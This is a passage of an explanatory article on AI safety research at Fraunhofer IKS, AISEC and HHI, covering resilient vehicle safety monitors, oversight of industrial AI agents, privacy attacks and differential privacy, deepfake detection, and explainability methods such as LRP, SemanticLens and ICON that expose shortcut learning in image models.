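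This concern for usefulness is also part of Trapp's definition of resilience, "optimizing utility whilst preserving safety in uncertain contexts", which he used in Fraunhofer IKS's *The story of resilience, Part 1* in September 2022 and again in 2025. His article on resilience in the trade magazine Elektronikpraxis, *KI und Resilienz*, is dated 28 October 2026, but it may be older because the magazine's web version lists a copy on a sister site as the original. The article's main idea goes back to at least 2022.

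His 2025 slides illustrate resilience with a fault that makes a car accelerate by itself. Engineers normally rate such a hazard in advance, from A to D (the strictest), by how often the situation arises, how well the driver can control it and how severe the harm would be. The fault gets a C at a pedestrian crossing in a city and a B on a highway, where the driver can control it more easily. The safety goal is set at the stricter level. Trapp wants the car to assess its actual situation while driving and adapt its behaviour. This could make machines less overcautious, but it also makes recognising the situation a safety function, because a car that mistook a city street for a highway would take too few precautions.

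Another of his proposals separates safety from comfort. The slides contrast braking distances of 24.1 and 9.6 metres, which match a car at 50 km/h braking gently at 4 m/s² or very hard at 10 m/s². A monitor that only has to prevent a collision could wait until the shorter distance to brake. A second component, which Trapp calls the counter-player, would drive smoothly enough that the monitor rarely has to act. The counter-player could use AI predictions and cloud data because safety would not depend on it. The monitor would still need to know the state of the road, because a car braking at 5 m/s² on a wet surface needs 19.3 metres to stop.

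On regulation, Trapp's most developed idea in these slides is a thought experiment about many independent agents that work with each other and with people, without central control. He asks why anyone would expect the safety methods for a saw blade cover to work there. He suggests considering a "safety constitution", in which operators and policymakers set the rules, parts of the shared system enforce them, and a judicial body can ban offending systems or their manufacturers. The proposal does not address the EU AI Act or specify who would have the power to exclude a manufacturer, and a ban would come after the harm. But it concerns groups of interacting agents, which the IAIS catalog does not cover.

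### AI agents and the need for a bounded task

This approach needs a bounded task. A robot hall has walls, known machines and trained workers, and the arm can simply stop. An AI agent that plans its own steps and uses other software has no comparable limits on the situations it may face. Fraunhofer IKS acknowledges the general problem that no single fixed solution suits every situation in an open setting that nobody can fully specify. The institute's response is resilience, but a system can adapt only to changes it detects.

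IKS now offers companies help with agents anyway, mostly by restoring the boundaries. Fraunhofer IKS's *Trustworthy AI Agents for Industry* describes a hazard analysis, limits on the data sources and loads an agent may handle, live monitoring of its decisions, and fixed rules to fall back on. People take over critical or ambiguous decisions. The institute also prepares documentation for the AI Act and updates the safety case automatically during operation. At a trade fair in June 2026, it planned to show agents that diagnose production faults, write control code and draft hazard analyses. It said the hazard analysis agent could cut some work from weeks to hours (Fraunhofer IKS's *Do you trust your AI agent?*).

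This seems sensible for an agent that schedules production within fixed limits. It is less convincing where an agent's actions are hard to reverse, because stopping the agent doesn't recall an order it has already sent. Human approval is also fallible, as Trapp recognises, because people may click "approved" without reading. They may not admit this in a survey, so the institute is working on measuring their attention with brain-computer interfaces.

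IKS also says that it validates the process around a language model rather than the model itself, so that a company can switch models without recertification. This is doubtful as a general rule, because a new model may fail in ways the old monitors were not designed to catch, and the worked example above shows how much the pattern of failures matters. A company should at least repeat its tests with the new model.

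### AISEC: from Claudia Eckert to Franziska Boenisch

A safety case for the robot arm usually doesn't account for people trying to fool the camera. AISEC, IKS's neighbour in Garching, deals with such attacks. Claudia Eckert started AISEC within Fraunhofer SIT, an older security institute, and led it for about 17 years. During that time it opened sites in Berlin and Weiden and moved to the Garching campus in 2019 (Fraunhofer AISEC).

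Eckert researches the security of systems and applications, including the small computers embedded in other devices. On 1 July 2025 she became president of acatech, Germany's national academy of science and engineering, after a unanimous vote by its executive committee (Fraunhofer AISEC). She kept her post at AISEC until the end of September 2026. She leads acatech with co-president Siegfried Russwurm, according to Falling Walls' *Claudia Eckert*.

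Franziska Boenisch joined Georg Sigl in leading AISEC on 1 October 2026 and took up her chair at TUM at the same time. Sigl, a director for 16 years, is now managing director.

Eckert's published comments on the acatech role were about innovation. In a LinkedIn post quoted by Fraunhofer, she called strengthening Germany's competitiveness "one of the key tasks for the future", which gives little indication of how she would regulate AI. AISEC's short announcement of the handover covers Boenisch's roles but includes no position on AI security or its rules, so it would be a mistake to attribute the institute's views to Boenisch after two months.

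### Privacy leaks from trained models

A trained model can reveal information about the people in its training data. Suppose a hospital trains a model on the records of stroke patients. If the model is noticeably more confident about records it was trained on, an attacker who already has somebody's record can test whether that person was among the patients. Some models also memorise parts of their data and can reproduce them. Removing names from the records doesn't prevent either problem.

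AISEC leads a project on this, ANONY-MED 2, with the Berlin hospital Charité and the company Smart Reporting. The partners are using stroke therapy as a test case for generating artificial patient data and for training models in a way that protects privacy. Fraunhofer AISEC announced in August 2026 that the partners plan an open toolkit and a handbook for hospitals.

The best-known standard for private training is differential privacy. It requires that the result of training would be almost as likely if any one person's record were missing. Formally, take two datasets A and B that differ in one person's record, and let M be the training procedure, which includes some randomness. For every set S of possible results,

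P(M(A) is in S) ≤ e^ε × P(M(B) is in S)

The number ε (epsilon) sets the strength of the guarantee, and smaller is stronger. Suppose an attacker thinks there is a 50% chance that a certain patient is in the data. With ε = 0.1, seeing the model can raise this to at most 52.5%. With ε = 1 the limit is 73%, and with ε = 8 it is 99.97%, which is hardly a limit at all. A developer who promises differential privacy without stating ε has therefore promised very little. (Many practical versions also add a small term, δ, which loosens the guarantee slightly.)

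Developers usually achieve this by limiting how much each record can change the model in a training step and then adding random noise. The guarantee holds whatever else the attacker knows. But the noise tends to make the model less accurate, especially for rare conditions and small groups, which have few records to average over. Differential privacy also doesn't stop a model from revealing general patterns. If the model shows that a certain drug is mostly for stroke patients, anyone can infer that a person who takes it has probably had a stroke, whether or not that person was in the data.

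### Deepfakes and AI-assisted attacks

AISEC also works on audio deepfakes, recordings in which software imitates a voice, and in 2025 it issued a release on detecting them with AI (Fraunhofer AISEC (2026)). Developers typically train detectors on real and synthetic speech to teach them to recognize the traces that voice generators leave behind. But a new generator may leave different traces, and a poor telephone line can hide them, so a good score on familiar fakes is weak evidence that a detector will catch future ones.

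A detector can also raise mostly false alarms when fakes are rare. Suppose a bank receives 100,000 calls, 100 of them with a fake voice. A detector that catches 95% of fakes and wrongly flags 2% of genuine callers would raise 95 correct alarms and 1,998 false ones, so fewer than one alarm in twenty would be right. The bank could use the detector to trigger an extra identity check, but not to block customers.

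AI also helps attackers more directly. In September 2026, Fraunhofer AISEC said that advances in AI agents were making it easier to find and exploit software flaws, and gave this as its reason for joining the seL4 Foundation. The foundation supports seL4, a very small operating-system core whose developers have proved mathematically that it follows its specification. Software with such a proof is appealing if attackers can search for flaws faster than defenders can repair them. The proof covers only the core, so an attacker can still exploit a flaw in an application running on it, but the core can keep the damage from spreading to other parts of the system.

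## Explaining what a model does: Wojciech Samek at Fraunhofer HHI

Engineers at IKS and AISEC mostly assume that a model will sometimes fail and build protection around it. Researchers at HHI try to find out why a model produces a particular output, which can reveal faults that nobody thought to protect against.

Wojciech Samek studied computer science at Humboldt University of Berlin, Heriot-Watt University and the University of Edinburgh, and completed his doctorate at TU Berlin in 2014. TU Berlin appointed him professor of machine learning and communications in May 2022, according to the Berlin Institute for the Foundations of Learning and Data (BIFOLD) in *Prof. Dr. Wojciech Samek*. He is also a BIFOLD fellow.

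Samek has long collaborated with Sebastian Lapuschkin, who leads the explainable AI group at HHI (Fraunhofer HHI, 2025), and Klaus-Robert Müller, who heads the machine learning group at TU Berlin and co-directs BIFOLD.

### Layer-wise relevance propagation

All three worked on layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP), the method that made the group well known. *On Pixel-Wise Explanations for Non-Linear Classifier Decisions by Layer-Wise Relevance Propagation* (Bach, Binder and colleagues, 2015) introduced LRP, which gives each pixel of an image a share of the model's output. (Sebastian Bach now publishes as Sebastian Lapuschkin.) Fraunhofer HHI's *Horses, Airplanes and the Question of What Explainable AI Actually Explains* describes LRP as the first method to explain neural networks' decisions systematically. BIFOLD's wording, "one of the first", is safer because other researchers had published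 related methods by 2014.

A neural network consists of layers of simple units called neurons. Each neuron multiplies the values it receives by weights, adds up the results and passes on a value of its own. LRP starts from the final output and works backwards. At each layer, it divides a neuron's score, called its relevance, among the neurons that fed into it, in proportion to what each contributed:

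R_i = Σ_j (a_i w_ij / Σ_k a_k w_kj) R_j

Here a_i is the value of neuron i, w_ij is the weight between neuron i and neuron j in the next layer, and R_j is the relevance that neuron j has already received. The calculation ends at the pixels, which software can then colour by relevance to make a heatmap.

For example, if a neuron has inputs 2 and 1 with weights 1 and 3, the inputs contribute 2 × 1 = 2 and 1 × 3 = 3 to its output of 5. These contributions are the inputs' shares, and LRP's central requirement is that the shares add up to the output.

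If the weights are instead 3 and −5, the contributions are 6 and −5, the output is 1, and the shares are also 6 and −5. Both shares are larger in magnitude than the output they should explain. This can get much worse in a deep network. Suppose a neuron's inputs contribute 6 and −5.95, which nearly cancel, and later layers have given the neuron a relevance of 1. Dividing by the sum of 0.05 produces shares of 120 and −119.

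Bach and colleagues therefore add a small stabilising term to the denominator, with the same sign as the sum. This keeps the shares within bounds, but they no longer add up to the output because the stabiliser absorbs the rest. Bach and colleagues also propose treating positive and negative contributions separately. The table applies these rules to the contributions of 6 and −5. Its last row shows a rule that splits the output in proportion to the absolute size of each contribution.

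| Rule | First input | Second input | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| Basic rule | 6 | −5 | 1 |
| Stabiliser of 1 | 3 | −2.5 | 0.5 |
| Positive contributions only | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| Absolute size | 0.55 | 0.45 | 1 |

A stabiliser of 1 loses half of the output here, but would lose only about 1% if the sum were 100. Stabilisers this large do occur in practice. For example, *Resolving challenges in deep learning-based analyses of histopathological images using explanation methods* describes a study of tissue images that used a stabiliser of 1 in the last layer.

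An explanation can be wrong even when its shares add up correctly. In the last row, the shares imply that both inputs supported the output, but the second counted against it. Bach and colleagues give a similar counterexample themselves. LRP is also a family of rules that can produce different heatmaps for the same decision.

### The horse classifier

The group's best-known discovery is that a model recognised horses by a photographer's tag. In *Unmasking Clever Hans predictors and assessing what machines really learn*, Lapuschkin, Wäldchen and colleagues (2019) compared two image classifiers on PASCAL VOC 2007, a public collection of 9,963 images. One was a deep neural network and the other was an older type of model based on Fisher vectors, which summarise an image's local features. Both had excellent test accuracy.

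The neural network's LRP heatmap highlighted the horse and rider, while the older model's highlighted the lower left corner, where about a fifth of the horse pictures had a source tag. The older model became much less confident that a picture showed a horse after the researchers cut out the tag. When they pasted the tag onto a picture of a Ferrari, the model's answer changed from "car" to "horse".

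The title refers to Clever Hans, a horse in early twentieth-century Berlin that seemed to do arithmetic but was reacting to its questioner's body language. Test accuracy had not revealed the problem because the test pictures came from the same collection as the training pictures and had the same tags. A high score on such a test shows only that a model works on similar pictures, not that it would recognise a horse without a tag in the corner.

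The team also developed SpRAy, which groups similar heatmaps so that people can examine the groups instead of thousands of individual heatmaps. It revealed four strategies for recognising horses, two of which relied on the tag. It also revealed a shortcut in the neural network, which had learned to recognise aeroplanes partly by the plain blue padding that the developers had added to the edges of pictures to make them square. The researchers had missed this when they inspected heatmaps by hand.

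Newer models have the same weakness. The review *Unmasking the Clever Hans effect in AI models* lists medical models that rely on hospital identifiers and language models that rely on patterns in prompts.

### From pixels to concepts, and to language models

A heatmap shows which part of a picture a model relied on, but not which feature it used there. If the area around a dog's head is highlighted, the model may have used the ears, the fur or the collar. Concept relevance propagation (CRP), which the group published in 2023, follows the relevance that passes through one chosen neuron or group of neurons. The user sees which part of the picture was relevant to that neuron, along with other pictures that activate it strongly. Fraunhofer HHI gives the example of a model that classifies Alzheimer's disease from brain scans. CRP let researchers compare the concepts the model had learned with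 the brain regions that doctors associate with the disease.

LRP needed further changes to work on transformers, the networks behind language models. Their attention layers multiply two quantities that both depend on the input, so it isn't obvious how to divide the relevance between them. According to *A Close Look at Decomposition-based XAI-Methods for Transformer Language Models* (2025), early versions of LRP for transformers applied its rules only inside the attention blocks, not in the other main type of block.

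In 2024, Reduan Achtibat, Samek, Lapuschkin and others presented AttnLRP, which also has rules for attention and normalisation layers. It needs only one backward pass through the network, as *Transformer Is Inherently a Causal Learner* (2026) explains, so it is practical for large models. Methods that hide one word at a time must run the model again for each word. The rules may still be incomplete, and *Revisiting LRP* (2025) calls the relevance of a word's position "the missing ingredient".

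### SemanticLens

With CRP, someone still has to look at each neuron's images and decide what they have in common. *Mechanistic understanding and validation of large AI models with SemanticLens* (Dreyer, Berend and colleagues, *Nature Machine Intelligence*, 14 August 2025) describes a method that automates much of this. SemanticLens first collects the images that activate a neuron most strongly (30 were enough in the main tests) and crops them to the relevant part.

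A second model, a version of CLIP, then turns each of these images into a list of numbers, and the average of these lists describes the neuron. CLIP was developed to place matching pictures and words close together, so a user can type "palm tree" and find the neurons whose descriptions are closest to those words. CRP adds a measure of how much each neuron contributed to a particular prediction.

For an audit, the user lists concepts that the model should use and those it shouldn't. The team did this for ResNet50v2, a widely used image classifier, and its category "ox". Curved horns were a valid concept, but the model also relied on neurons for palm trees, carts and Indian people, who often appear in the training pictures of oxen.

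The researchers tested this with artificial pictures that contained no ox. When the pictures had only one of the three misleading features, the model could still tell them from real pictures of oxen almost perfectly, but when they had all three, "ox" was among its top five answers more than half the time.

They then audited 26 more categories and found misleading or background features in every one, such as snow for "shovel" and a child for "screwdriver". This suggests that the horse tag was not an isolated case. It doesn't mean the model is useless for all 26 categories, because some background is helpful and the audit measured the model's reliance on these features, not its errors.

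The skin cancer study is more important for safety. The team examined a model that distinguishes melanoma from other skin conditions and found neurons for signs that dermatologists use, such as irregular streaks, but also for rulers, plasters and reddish skin. The model treated red skin and blue plasters as strong evidence against melanoma, which is alarming because a patient can have a plaster next to a tumour.

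Dreyer and colleagues tried removing 40 of the 512 neurons in the second-to-last layer and, separately, retraining the model on pictures with such artefacts added at random. Both repairs slightly improved accuracy on clean pictures (for melanoma, from 71.4% to 72.8%). But when the researchers added a red tint, the model with neurons removed still lost more than 20 points of accuracy on harmless cases. Only retraining made the model much less sensitive to the artefacts.

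SemanticLens correctly identified the problem, but removing the neurons it flagged didn't fix it. The model probably also carried the information in neurons that nobody had labelled, so an auditor who finds the "plaster neurons" should not assume they are the only ones.

The method also depends on CLIP. In March 2025, BIFOLD reported that foundation models, including CLIP, often make correct predictions based only on artefacts in the data. People also still have to choose the concepts for an audit and inspect neurons that match none of them, although the SemanticLens paper describes the method as working without human input.

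### Concepts that occur together

Another pitfall in searching for concepts inside a model is finding one the model doesn't use. A common tool, the linear probe, tests whether a concept can be predicted from the activity in a layer. Income, for example, may be predictable from the activity of a brain scan model simply because it correlates with age, even if the model makes no use of income.

*ICON decomposition* (Rane, Simnacher and colleagues, 2026) addresses this by considering all the concepts together. Researchers in Tübingen and at the Charité hospital led the work, and Samek and two HHI colleagues are among the co-authors. ICON calculates how much of the variation in a layer each concept explains, given the other concepts and the outcome. If two concepts explain the same variation, ICON attributes it to the stronger one. It also reports how much variation none of the concepts explains.

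In simulations where the right answer was known, ICON's errors in two inner layers were 0.34 and 0.22, on a scale from 0 (exact) to 1. The best of seven other methods had errors of 0.52 and 0.39. ICON did clearly better, but even an error of 0.22 means it assigned 22% of the importance to the wrong place.

The team also trained a skin cancer model without any pictures showing a certain microscope artefact, so the model couldn't have learned to use it as a shortcut. They then audited the model with pictures in which the artefact often appeared alongside melanoma. ICON gave the artefact less than 1% of the importance in the last two layers, while the linear probe gave it up to 12%.

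In another test, a model identified binge drinkers from brain scans with 60.0% accuracy, compared with 50% for guessing. ICON's results suggested that the model was mostly recognising people's sex. When the researchers retrained it on data in which sex and drinking were unrelated, accuracy fell to 53.3%, so it lost two-thirds of its advantage over guessing.

Giving shared credit to the stronger concept reduces false alarms, but it could hide a weaker shortcut that the model uses. ICON also can't detect a concept missing from the user's list. For a model that estimates age from brain scans, about 22% of the variation in the output remained unexplained. Rane and colleagues recommend confirming any suspected shortcut with a separate test, as they did for binge drinking.

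### Are the heatmaps faithful?

An explanation is faithful if it reflects what the model used to make its prediction. A heatmap that outlines a bird may look convincing without being faithful, because a simple edge detector would also outline the bird without using the model.

In *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018) devised a way to test this worry. They replaced a trained model's weights with random ones, layer by layer from the output down, and checked whether the heatmaps changed. They also trained models on randomly shuffled labels. Guided Backpropagation failed because it produced nearly the same heatmaps for trained and randomised networks. Plain gradients, which measure how the output responds to small changes in each pixel, passed.

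Adebayo and colleagues tested gradients multiplied by the input, which in some networks is equivalent to the basic form of LRP. The bird stayed visible after randomisation, but the pattern of positive and negative values changed almost immediately.

Sixt, Granz and Landgraf (2019) criticized LRP more directly in *When Explanations Lie*. They showed that several popular variants largely ignore a network's later layers, which is a serious flaw because the last layer determines the answer. In one picture with a cat and a dog, the heatmap for "Persian cat" was almost identical to the one for "King Charles spaniel".

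In their explanation, the variant that keeps only positive contributions multiplies the relevance by a table of non-negative numbers at every layer. Each multiplication mixes the scores, a bit like repeated averaging, so after enough layers the result has nearly the same pattern whatever the starting point. Negative numbers can prevent this, and the basic rule is not affected. But variants that keep more of the negative contributions tend to produce noisier heatmaps, so users may prefer the less faithful versions.

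Samek's group replied in 2022 with *Shortcomings of Top-Down Randomization-Based Sanity Checks* (Binder, Weber and colleagues), which proved that random noise does extremely well on the 2018 test because one noisy heatmap never resembles another. They also argued that some similarity is to be expected when the later layers are randomised. If the early layers ignore the surface of a lake, for example, it will remain irrelevant whatever happens in the later ones. When they covered parts of a picture and measured the effect on the output, LRP predicted the effect better than gradients did. *Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2021) had already found that results of the randomisation test depend on the task.

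The reply gives good reasons not to rank methods by this test alone. But failing it can still be a problem even though noise can pass, and neither argument explains why a cat and a dog should get the same heatmap. The covering test isn't decisive either, because Guided Backpropagation also did well on it, although its heatmaps barely depend on the trained weights. In a picture with one main object, covering the object will change the output, so any heatmap that outlines it may score well.

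Both sides have a point, so the practical approach is to treat a heatmap as a hypothesis and test it. The horse study is convincing mainly because the researchers moved the tag and the model's answer changed. An assessor could also request heatmaps for two different answers to the same picture and reject any method that produces the same heatmap for both.

### Do explanations improve decisions?

Most of this evidence concerns developers looking for faults. It says much less about a doctor who sees a heatmap next to a diagnosis.

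An explanation can increase a doctor's trust in a model and make decisions slightly worse. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a model is right about 90 of 100 skin lesions. Without explanations, a doctor corrects six of its ten errors but overrules four of its correct answers, so 92 final decisions are right. With convincing heatmaps, the doctor trusts the model more, corrects only two errors and overrules one correct answer, so 91 are right.

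In the SemanticLens study, more than 218 online participants judged how clear or similar the concepts looked, and their judgements agreed well with the software's measures (correlations above 0.74). A study of decisions would instead need to compare how many errors doctors make working alone, with the model, and with the model and its explanations.

In Fraunhofer HHI's 2025 article, Samek raised the open questions of which explanations help which users in which contexts, and how people could feed corrections back into a model. He expects the field to move from explaining decisions afterwards to making explanation part of how people work with AI. The XAI 2.0 manifesto, a 2024 paper by Luca Longo, Samek and many others, lists open problems, including how to evaluate explanations and suit them to their users.

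### Samek on aircraft parts, users and regulation

Samek compares AI models with an Airbus A340-600, which has more than four million parts. Engineers have to understand and document each part's function and reliability, but the role of most neurons in a model is unknown. He presents SemanticLens as a way to close this gap.

The comparison is useful as a goal, but it makes the task sound easier than it is. Engineers design a part for a purpose and can test it against a specification. Training gives a neuron whatever role helps the model, and Dreyer and colleagues found neurons with several unrelated roles. The skin cancer study also shows that a fault can remain after researchers remove the parts that seem responsible. On 3 December 2026, Anthropic's interpretability team shifted its focus from fully explaining neural networks toward safety work that can produce benefits within 18 months,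 as Jack Lindsey announced in *Interpretability team priorities update*.

Samek co-wrote a June 2025 white paper for Plattform Lernende Systeme, a German network of AI experts, on who should be told what about an AI system, how and for what purpose (BIFOLD). For example, a list of relevant neurons would help a bank's developers, who need to know whether the model relies on gender, but not a refused loan applicant who wants to know what to change.

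The SemanticLens paper argues that laws such as the EU AI Act underline the need for transparency and conformity assessment, and that developers urgently need ways to validate a model's individual components. It doesn't propose a specific legal duty. The Act's loosely worded rule on interpreting a system's output requires much less than this kind of validation. Requiring developers to document every neuron would be premature while different methods give conflicting results about what neurons do. A more realistic rule would require them to test for known shortcuts, such as plasters in skin pictures, and show how the model's answers change when the shortcut is removed.
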